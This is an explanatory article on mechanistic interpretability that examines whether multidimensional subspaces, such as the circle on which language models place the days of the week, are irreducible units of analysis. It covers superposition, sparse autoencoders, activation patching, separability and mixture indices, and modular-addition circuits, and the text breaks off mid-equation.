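# Irreducible multidimensional features in neural networks: the evidence that subspaces are units of analysis

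## Neurons, directions and subspaces as candidate units

An irreducible multidimensional feature is a property that a neural network represents with two or more numbers together, and that no change of coordinates can split into simpler properties. The best-known example is the day of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the seven days on a circle in calendar order. The circle lies in a plane, and following the days around it requires both of the plane's coordinates.

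The question of which units to analyze comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs. Because a network's internal parts are produced by training rather than designed, researchers have to decide what counts as a part. Candidates include single neurons, directions (fixed combinations of many neurons), and small subspaces, such as the plane that represents the days of the week.

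### Coordinates with and without a special meaning

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token at each layer. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token, so each activation vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

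The layers share one running vector per token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as the stream before it plus two updates:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) acts on each position separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector to a longer one, the function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the stream. A common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries that pass through $\sigma$ are the neurons.

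Because $\sigma$ works entry by entry, its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees so that one runs along the vector, its coordinates become (1.41, 0), and applying ReLU in those coordinates leaves the vector unchanged. The original axes therefore have a special role in the computation. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such a set of axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for an axis of this kind.

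The residual stream has no such entry-by-entry function. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix to match would change the coordinates but not what the network computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a trained model, after a small change to its normalization step, and its loss barely changed. In practice, the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. In a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates, 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. The researchers tentatively attributed this to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. Models they trained with a rotated stream performed just as well without the extreme values in the stream, so the pattern seems to be an unnecessary by-product of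 training.

Tests of neurons need to distinguish an MLP's hidden activations from its output, because the output is part of the residual stream and only the hidden activations have a privileged basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind subject-verb agreement and needed about 100 times fewer coordinates from the hidden activations than from the output.

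### More features than neurons

Special axes make features more likely to line up with neurons, but many features do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older vision model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

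The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues produced it in small ReLU networks trained to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

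A network can store five features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon, as long as few of them are active together. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a modest threshold removes the 0.31s. But if two features that are not neighbours are both active with strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a reading of 0.62.

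A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that can only be on or off and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favour a neuron that fires for two features, even though the network has not packed features into nearly perpendicular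 directions.

### Two claims in the linear representation hypothesis

Features that do not align with individual neurons may still align with directions in activation space. Early work on word vectors suggested this, because the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this observation. Elhage and colleagues (2022) stated it by writing the activation vector as $\sum_i x_i W_i$, where $W_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its strength.

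Engels and colleagues separate that formula into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that the model's state is a sparse sum of representations, meaning that only a few are active at a time. The weekday circle is evidence against the first claim but not the second. One can keep the sum and let some of its terms be points in a plane by writing $\sum_i V_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers and $V_i$ is a matrix that places it in activation space.

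Chris Olah, who co-authored the original formula, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated the one-dimensionality of features with their linear behaviour. Linear behaviour, in Olah's sense, means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its meaning. A circular feature can satisfy both conditions. If the days of the week lie on a circle, each day has its own angle around the centre, and a longer vector at Tuesday's angle represents Tuesday more strongly. Olah regards linearity as the much deeper property and expects most interpretability work to adapt with little change if some features turn out to have several dimensions.

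The dispute over subspaces is narrower than the word "nonlinear" suggests. It is about how many dimensions each feature has when activation vectors are written as sums of features, and hardly at all about whether they can be written that way.

### The weekday circle

In an idealized version, the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and day α has coordinates cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7).

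| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The second has a different value for each of the seven days, but puts them in the wrong order. It also can't distinguish every time between the days, since the point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday has the same second coordinate as Tuesday. Mistral 7B does produce such in-between points. When Engels and colleagues gave it phrases such as "very late on Monday", its activations shifted along the circle towards the next day.

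Moving forward in time also mixes the coordinates. Moving two days ahead rotates the circle by about 103 degrees, so the new first coordinate is −0.22 times the old first coordinate minus 0.97 times the old second. Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, but moving two days ahead changes it to −0.90 for Tuesday (giving Thursday) and leaves it at 0.62 for Sunday (giving Tuesday). A network that added days by rotation would therefore need the whole plane. The existence of the circle does not establish whether any language model adds days this way.

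Researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to see a plane inside hundreds of dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. For example, the four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a variance of 2.5 along each original coordinate, but 4 along the diagonal through (2, 2) and 1 along the other diagonal. The first component therefore holds 80% of the total variance. Keeping only that component would leave (2, 2) and (−2, −2) far apart but put (1, −1) and (−1, 1) together at zero.

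PCA ranks directions by variance, which need not match their meaning. In GPT-2's weekday activations, the first component tracked how strongly the model represented a day at all, and the circle appeared in the second and third. Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone. Olah also warns against treating later components as noise just because the early ones give a clean picture, since a network may bend a shape through further dimensions to keep neighbouring points distinguishable.

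### Sparse autoencoders

PCA returns at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, which is too few if superposition is real. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can return many more. It is a small network trained on a large collection of activation vectors, and it rewrites each vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1 from a learned dictionary, and each $f_i$ is zero or positive. An entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its activation, is a latent. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, trained on 8 billion activation vectors. Training minimizes

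$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the use of many or strong latents. Suppose that $x$ = (3, 4), $b$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Two latents along the axes reconstruct $x$ exactly with activations 3 and 4, at a penalty of 0.7. A single latent along (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of 5 and a penalty of 0.5, so its loss is lower. The loss falls slightly further if that activation drops to 4.95, because the penalty decreases by more than the error increases. As a result, SAEs of this type systematically underestimate how strongly a feature is present, which is called the shrinkage effect. Fixing the length of the directions also prevents the SAE from halving every activation and doubling every direction, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

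The same arithmetic favors separate directions over the plane. Reconstructing Tuesday from latents along the plane's two axes takes activations of about 0.62 and 0.78, for a total of about 1.4, while a single latent pointing at Tuesday needs an activation of only 1. An SAE with latents to spare can therefore lower its total activation by learning seven directions, one per day, without representing the circle they form.

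### Activation patching

PCA and SAEs describe activations. To learn whether the network uses what they describe, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate activation patching with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with its saved value. Researchers usually measure the effect using the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends. Suppose the logit for "Rome" is 5 higher than the logit for "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt and 5 lower on the Louvre prompt. If it is 1 lower in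 the patched run, patching the component has moved the output 6 of the 10 units towards "Paris".

Putting activations from a successful run into a failing one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting wrong activations into a successful run tests whether it is necessary. If the answer requires both components A and B, restoring A alone achieves nothing, but corrupting A alone ruins the answer. If either component is enough, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but corrupting A alone has no effect. Real models contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of the loss, so a weak effect does not show that a component does nothing.

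The experimenter can also patch a subspace and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. In the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the experimenter would replace Monday's coordinates in the plane, (1.00, 0.00), with Thursday's, (−0.90, 0.43). If the model uses the plane to identify the starting day, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

### Three meanings of "fundamental unit"

Engels and colleagues call the weekday and month circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in the tasks they studied. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes subspaces as "better fundamental units to build circuits" (a circuit is the set of parts that carry out a task). Bricken and colleagues, writing about directions, leave open whether features are fundamental or only "a convenient post-hoc description". The word "fundamental" covers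 at least three claims, which require different evidence.

A unit is fundamental in the statistical sense if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Recorded activations from many inputs are enough to test this. The formal definition of irreducibility is statistical in this sense, and Engels and colleagues list as a limitation that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based".

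In the descriptive sense, a unit is fundamental if it belongs to the shortest accurate description of the activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an SAE as a code for transmitting activations and judges it by the length of the message. Sparsity usually shortens the message, but not always. Describing the weekdays in GPT-2 small with seven separate directions takes 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers. Describing them with a plane takes 2 × 768 = 1,536, plus 14 for the positions of the days in it. The plane is the better description if the seven points lie in it; otherwise it is shorter but less accurate. A fair test compares the two descriptions at equal error, on activations that neither was fitted to.

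In the computational sense, which is the most demanding, a unit is fundamental if the network itself reads and writes it as one variable. Recordings cannot establish this. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the evidence they need. They place a trained SAE on the lowest rung because it shows that a sparse basis fits the data, but not that the basis is unique or that the model uses it. Claims about use require interventions, and they hold only for the prompts and changes tested.

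A feature's statistical structure does not always match how a network uses it. Engels and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude, which might split into statistically independent parts, although a network estimating the distance between two cities would have to use both together. They also mention a U-shaped arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 100 in GPT-2, which the researchers who found it say has no causal effect on the model's output.

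A successful patch of the weekday plane is consistent with two explanations. Later layers may treat the position on the circle as one continuous quantity, or they may have seven separate detectors, one for each day, that happen to lie in the same plane. Swapping Monday for Thursday changes the answer in both cases. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to patch in positions that no weekday produces, or work out what the weights that read from the plane compute.

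## What makes a multidimensional feature irreducible

Any two directions span a plane. If a network has one direction for "written in French" and another for "mentions a dog", calling the plane they span a feature would add nothing to the two directions. Researchers therefore need a criterion that the weekday plane meets and the French-and-dog plane fails. Engels and colleagues base theirs on how the points are distributed. A plane holds a single irreducible feature if no rotation and shift of the axes breaks the distribution into simpler pieces. Otherwise, it holds more than one feature.

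### Separable features and mixtures

In their definition, a feature is a function $f$ that maps some of the inputs to points in $d_f$-dimensional space. The feature is active on those inputs, and its sparsity is the fraction of inputs on which it is inactive. For example, a function that maps integer tokens to evenly spaced points on a line is a one-dimensional feature, and its sparsity is 0.99 if 1% of tokens are integers. Over many inputs, a feature's points form a probability distribution $p$.

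The test looks for new axes:

$$f \mapsto Rf + c = (a, b)$$

The matrix $R$ rotates or reflects the axes, $c$ shifts them, $a$ holds the first few of the new coordinates and $b$ holds the rest. The feature is reducible if some choice of $R$ and $c$ makes it separable or makes it a mixture:

- It is separable if $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$, which means that knowing $a$ gives no information about $b$.
- It is a mixture if $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$ for some $w > 0$, where the two parts never overlap. The symbol $\delta(b)$ means that $b$ is exactly zero, so a share $w$ of the points needs fewer coordinates than the others.

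Engels and colleagues suggest latitude and longitude as a separable pair. If every longitude were equally common at every latitude, they would be independent, and one could study them as two one-dimensional features. On a real map this is only roughly true. Almost all the land at 45 degrees south is in South America and New Zealand, so knowing that a place is at that latitude narrows down its longitude, and the two are not strictly independent.

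A one-hot code, which gives each category its own axis, is a mixture. Suppose a network represents poodles along one axis and beagles along another, with a larger coordinate the more prominent the dog is in the text. If no text is about both, every poodle text has a beagle coordinate of zero, and vice versa. The plane then contains two features that are never active at the same time.

A Gaussian distribution in several dimensions (a multidimensional bell curve) is always separable. Its coordinates along its principal axes are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian are independent.

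Points spread evenly around the unit circle also have uncorrelated coordinates, because every point $(x, y)$ has a counterpart $(x, -y)$ that cancels its contribution. But the coordinates are not independent, since if $x$ is 0.6, $y$ must be 0.8 or −0.8. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, because the distribution is the same after any rotation. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, which together have zero probability, so the circle isn't a mixture either and is therefore irreducible.

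The separability condition is older than its use on language models. In signal processing, researchers split recordings into statistically independent sources, and Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, called a random vector irreducible if it contains no independent component of lower dimension. The paper states that every random vector with finite covariance splits into irreducible independent parts in only one way, apart from the order of the parts and the choice of coordinates within each. Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, prove such a uniqueness result and build an algorithm on the proof. Gaussian parts are an exception, since a round Gaussian cloud has independent coordinates along every pair of perpendicular axes. Otherwise, a distribution's independent parts do not depend on the algorithm used to find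 them. The theorem does not extend to mixtures.

Theis allows any invertible change of coordinates, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations, reflections and shifts. The difference matters under superposition. If a network stores two independent features along directions 72 degrees apart, and each varies uniformly between 0 and 1, their sum fills a parallelogram. A shear can turn the parallelogram into a rectangle and recover the two independent coordinates, but a rotation cannot. Under the strict definition from Engels and colleagues, these activations are therefore irreducible, even though two independent features produced them. This false dependence weakens as the directions approach perpendicular, which is one reason to measure degrees of reducibility.

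### Two indices for degrees of reducibility

Engels and colleagues soften each condition into a number. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that $a$ reveals about $b$, and the minimum runs over all rotations and all ways of dividing the coordinates. It is zero for a separable feature. The $\epsilon$-mixture index is

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\!\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

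In a plane, $v$ and $c$ define a straight line, and the mixture index is the largest share of the points that a thin band around any line can contain. The band extends on each side by $\epsilon$ times the root-mean-square distance of the points from the line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The points on a circle of radius 1 have a root-mean-square distance of $\sqrt{1/2 + t^2}$ from a line at distance $t$ from the centre. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, the band around a line through the centre extends 0.071 to each side and contains 4.5% of the circle. But the offset $c$ is free, so the line can move outwards to where the circle runs almost parallel to it. At $t$ = 0.887, the band extends 0.113 to each side and covers distances from 0.773 to 1.000. It contains an arc of 78.7 degrees, so the index is 78.7/360, or about 0.22. Moving the line further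 out shortens the arc.

Seven equally spaced points score 2/7, about 0.29. A line can pass through any two of them, but a band containing three must be at least 0.38 wide, and the band allowed in that region is only about 0.22 wide. Twelve equally spaced points, one for each month, score 3/12, because three neighbouring months fit within the band.

The table compares these shapes with three reducible distributions.

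| Distribution in a plane | Separability index | Mixture index at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even square (idealized latitude and longitude) | 0 | 0.11 |
| Round Gaussian cloud | 0 | 0.08 |
| Two equally common dog breeds on separate axes | 1 bit | 0.5 or slightly more |
| Seven equally spaced points | 1.95 bits | 0.29 |
| Even circle | no upper limit | 0.22 |

Both indices are necessary. The dog breeds have strongly dependent coordinates, since a nonzero poodle coordinate rules out a beagle, and only the mixture index shows that they are reducible. The method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* starts with many small subspaces and trains a rotation by minimizing the distances between nearest neighbours within them. During training, it merges any two subspaces whose mutual information is above a threshold, and it stops when no such pair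 remains. This rule can merge features that are dependent only because they exclude each other.

The mixture index depends on how common each part is. In an example from *Notes on Geometry Papers*, 60% of the active tokens in a plane lie on one axis and 40% lie on the other, which gives an index of about 0.60. With ten equally common breeds, each on its own axis, the index would be 0.9, because nine tenths of the points have a zero on any given axis.

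Neither index is easy to compute exactly. For two-dimensional features, Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles and estimate the mutual information at each by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid. The grid makes the circle's infinite mutual information finite, but it also overstates dependence in small samples, since 1,000 independent points in 1,600 cells will look related by chance. To find the best band, the researchers replace its sharp edge with a gradual one, which they sharpen over 10,000 steps of gradient descent. On an artificial feature made of a cloud and a line, the band contained 36% of the points, against 18% for a feature designed to be irreducible. They use half a bit as the threshold for separability in these examples, but concede that the degree of reducibility is "possibly subjective".

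### Seven exact points fail the strict definition

Under a literal reading of the definition, the days of the week are a reducible feature. If each day always produces exactly the same point, we can draw a line through Monday and Tuesday and rotate the axes so that $b$ is the distance from that line. Two sevenths of the points then have $b = 0$ and the rest do not, so the feature is a mixture of two non-overlapping groups with $w$ = 2/7. Any other pair of days would also work, as would a single day, since one point also lies on a line. By the same reasoning, no feature with a finite number of values is irreducible.

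Adding noise reverses the result. If each day is a small blob, a line of zero width contains none of the probability, so the weekdays count as irreducible. Their circular arrangement isn't the reason, because the dog breeds also count as irreducible once a little noise moves their points off the axes. The strict definition therefore rejects too many features when the data are exact and too few when they are noisy.

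Giving the line some width largely removes this sensitivity. The mixture index can then distinguish features that share a plane from features that each have their own axis. If a network gave each day of the week its own axis in a seven-dimensional space, six of the seven days would have a zero on Monday's axis, and the index would be 6/7. In the plane, where a line can pass through any two days, it is 2/7. The index still depends on how often people mention each day. If Friday and Saturday made up 45% of the mentions, it would be at least 0.45, even with the circle unchanged.

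Even a low score doesn't establish that activations lie between the days. Seven points can share a plane without the network using the arcs between them. If activations do fill the arcs, each line meets the circle in a set of zero probability, so the strict definition correctly classes the feature as irreducible, and the mixture index falls from 0.29 to 0.22. Engels and colleagues do not require continuity, but they treat it as evidence for irreducibility. Chris Olah, writing for Anthropic, considers it some reason to speak of one multidimensional feature instead of several one-dimensional ones that occur together. His example is a network that places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, much as Mistral 7B shifts "very late on Monday" towards the next day.

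### Superposition with subspaces

Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis in terms of irreducible features. In their version, an activation vector is the sum $\sum_i V_i f_i$ of far more features than the layer has dimensions, and each $f_i$ is sparse, irreducible and low-dimensional. The features' subspaces are pairwise $\delta$-orthogonal, which means that the dot product of unit vectors from two different subspaces is at most $\delta$ in absolute value.

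The hypothesis also requires features to have independent values whenever they are active together, which is a strong requirement. "Saturday night" and "Monday morning" are common phrases, so the day of the week and the time of day are probably dependent in ordinary text. Taken strictly, the hypothesis would treat them as one larger feature, even if the network stores them in perpendicular subspaces and reads them separately.

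How many subspaces fit? For single directions, a standard result, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees at least $e^{Cd\delta^2}$ of them in $d$ dimensions, where $C$ is a constant. For subspaces of up to $d_{\max}$ dimensions, the appendix by Engels and colleagues guarantees

$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\, e^{C (d/d_{\max}^2)\, \delta^2}$$

The proof takes a list of nearly perpendicular vectors and groups them, $d_{\max}$ at a time. Grouping increases the overlap, so vectors that overlap by at most $\eta$ give subspaces that overlap by at most $\eta d_{\max}/(1 - \eta d_{\max})$. To keep planes within $\delta$ = 0.1, the vectors have to stay within 0.1/(2 × 1.1), or about 0.045. Because the count depends exponentially on the square of the overlap, this tighter limit reduces it sharply. When the lemma guarantees a million directions with overlap of at most 0.1, this argument guarantees about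 nine planes with the same limit.

From this reduction, the researchers infer that networks will use multidimensional features only where a representation needs them, though they note that the bound assumes the worst case, in which every feature has the maximum dimension. But the inference relies on a guaranteed minimum number of features, and other arrangements fit many more. *On Block Coherence of Frames* (Calderbank, Thompson and Xie, 2013) studies the same measure of overlap and describes a construction that adapts easily to this problem. Each unit vector $p$ in $d/2$ dimensions defines a plane in $d$ dimensions, consisting of all vectors $(\alpha p, \beta p)$. Two such planes overlap exactly as much as the vectors that define them, so $d$ dimensions can hold at least as many planes as $d/2$ dimensions can hold directions. If $d$ dimensions are guaranteed to hold a million directions,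 they are therefore also guaranteed to hold a thousand planes.

Each plane contains two perpendicular directions, so a space can hold at most half as many nearly perpendicular planes as nearly perpendicular directions. If it could hold at most a million such directions, it could hold at most 500,000 such planes. Fewer planes than directions do fit, but the appendix's bound overstates the difference.

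Calderbank and colleagues also give a lower limit on the worst overlap among $m$ subspaces of dimension $r$ in $n$ dimensions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{mr - n}{n(m-1)}}$$

In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, any set of 10,000 directions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.035. For 10,000 planes, this lower bound rises to 0.050.

### Linearity as adding and scaling

Olah's definition of a linear representation requires features to add and their intensity to correspond to length. This constrains the shape of a feature, because every point has to lie on a ray from zero along which only the intensity changes. The definition has no condition on independence or mixtures.

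If the weekday circle is centred on zero, its rays fill a disc. If the network also has a direction for the presence of any weekday, the points become $(r, r\cos\theta, r\sin\theta)$, where $r$ is the intensity and $\theta$ the day. These points form a cone with its tip at zero, which is curved and needs three coordinates but is still linear in Olah's sense.

A one-dimensional feature can fail the same test. If integers are equally spaced along a line from zero, doubling the vector for 3 gives the vector for 6. The vector's length therefore indicates which integer is represented, so it can't also indicate intensity.

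Intensity also complicates the statistical test. Suppose the angle is evenly distributed and the intensity follows the Rayleigh distribution, a bell-like curve over positive numbers. The disc is then a round Gaussian cloud, so its two coordinates are independent and the plane is separable, even though the angle still gives the time of the week as precisely as before. The cone's third coordinate restores the dependence because it equals the length of the vector formed by the other two. A researcher who tests only the plane could therefore discard a circular feature because of how its intensity varies.

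Olah describes a feature of this type as an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, one for each ray, none of which is special. This is why linear probes, which read a property along a single direction, also work on multidimensional features. A probe for Tuesday, for example, can use Tuesday's ray. The reading is imperfect because Monday and Wednesday, at the same intensity as Tuesday, score 0.62 along that ray. A threshold of 0.8 excludes them, but a Monday of double the intensity scores 1.25 and passes. Olah considers adding approximate readability as a third condition but leaves open how to formalize it.

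### Readable features that do not add up to the activation

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat linear representation and linear accessibility as separate hypotheses. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature values times fixed vectors. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, the activation's dot product with some probe vector recovers the feature's value to within a small error. The probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors, but it need not point in the same direction as the feature's own vector.

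The two hypotheses require different numbers of dimensions. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them exactly from a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$. For linear probes, the factor $k$ becomes roughly $k^2$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery and quadruples those needed for linear recovery. As a result, activations can be a sum of features that no linear probe can read accurately.

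Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has given a counterexample in the other direction, in which linear probes read every feature but the features do not add up to the activation. In his example, a model stores a thousand animal features in a space of only fifty dimensions. The space has fifty directions for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal's vector is a combination of them. Some circuits read the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants, while others read the attributes, for example to infer that a furry animal may trouble people with allergies. All 1,050 features are scalars that the model reads along a direction.

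An example with two attributes shows why "bear" and its attributes cannot all be terms in one sum. Suppose the size and furriness directions are perpendicular, and "bear" is the vector (0.71, 0.71). When a bear is present, circuits read 1 along the bear direction and 0.71 along each attribute direction. Multiplying each direction by its reading and adding the results gives (1.41, 1.41), which is twice the actual activation. Halving every coefficient would fix the sum, but the coefficients would no longer match the values the circuits read.

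Choosing only animals or only attributes as the features doesn't solve the problem. With animals, a circuit that reads size has a thousand small connections, and with attributes, a circuit that reads "cat" has fifty. Bushnaq argues that circuits still respond to the elephant direction in particular, and that a diagram drawn in terms of attributes would hide those circuits. Bushnaq makes this point in reply to the objection that an elephant in this model is nothing more than its attributes, so only the attributes are basic.

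The example affects multidimensional features, though it was not aimed at them. Under the restated superposition hypothesis, an activation is still one sum in which each feature appears once. Treating the fifty-dimensional space as a single block would capture both sets of features, but would no longer identify which directions inside it the circuits read.

### Manifolds, and two ways to count dimensions

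A subspace says where a feature can lie and leaves open which points it takes. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe the points as well. In their model, the additive mixture of manifolds, an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of active manifolds (smooth shapes such as curves or surfaces), $m_i$ is a position on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. If each manifold is a single ray, the model reduces to a sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues present the model as a setting for proofs and explicitly do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

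In this model, a feature's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on its shape, and its ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the shape.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Ambient dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | 1 | 3 |
| Filled disc | 2 | 2 |
| Cone | 2 | 3 |

The question "is this feature one-dimensional?" is ambiguous. A circle that represents the time of the week is one-dimensional in the sense that a single number gives the position on it. But no single direction contains the circle, so its ambient dimension, the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains it, is two. The dispute about subspaces concerns this second sense. The room a feature takes up in the network also depends on its ambient dimension. In the model, superposition occurs when the features' ambient dimensions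 add up to more than the dimension of the layer.

The additive mixture does not specify where one manifold ends and the next begins. Suppose a network represents the weekday on a circle in one plane and the month on a circle in a perpendicular plane, and both are always active together. The sums form a torus, a doughnut-like surface, in four dimensions. The equation holds whether we describe the activations as two circles or as one torus. Under the separability criterion, the torus splits into two circles if day and month are independent, and otherwise remains one feature with an ambient dimension of four.

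### What the statistics leave out

Both indices depend only on the distribution of points. Replacing every later layer of the network with random weights would not change them, but running the same network on different text would. In a collection that mentions only Saturdays and Sundays, for example, the day-of-the-week feature is reduced to two points on a line, which makes it one-dimensional. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on six levels, from presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. An irreducibility score belongs near the lower end because it involves no intervention.

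Engels and colleagues considered a definition that would start from the computation. Let $P$ project activations onto a subspace, let $M$ stand for the rest of the network, and let $h$ be whatever one wants to know about the output, such as which weekday the model ranks highest. The subspace is a representation space for a set of prompts if, for every pair of activations $x$ and $x'$ from the set,

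$$h\big(M((I-P)x + Px')\big) = h\big(M(x')\big)$$

Replacing only the part of $x$ that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of $x'$ must produce the full answer for $x'$. The whole activation space always meets this condition, so the relevant subspace is the smallest one that meets it. If that subspace has two or more dimensions, the representation is multidimensional for that task.

Under the computational definition, whether a feature is irreducible depends on the task. In the idealized weekday circle, a direction that points halfway between Saturday and Sunday gives 0.90 for both of those days, 0.22 for Friday and Monday, and negative numbers for the rest. A network that only had to recognize weekends could use that direction alone, but one that rotated the circle to name the day two days later would need both coordinates. The two networks could still have identical activations,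 and therefore identical values for both indices. The researchers chose the statistical definition as their main one because the computational one requires a particular set of prompts, which rules out an unsupervised search for unknown features.

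## Small networks whose computation can be worked out

When researchers train a small network on a task with a known solution, they may be able to work out from the weights how the network reaches its answers. They can then test whether it computes with a plane, which they can't establish from recorded activations alone. The most thoroughly studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around. For example, 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7, because 8 is one more than 7.

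### Modular addition on circles

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a transformer to add modulo 53. Each number had a trainable vector of 256 entries, its embedding, which started out random. The network soon got every training example right but failed on sums outside the training set. Much later it began to get those right too, a delay known as grokking. At that point, PCA showed the 53 embeddings arranged in a circle. The timing linked the circle to the network's success on new sums but did not show how the network used it.

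Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the mechanism in a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. Its embedding places each number $a$ on a circle at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … goes around the circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using the angle-addition formulas:

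$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
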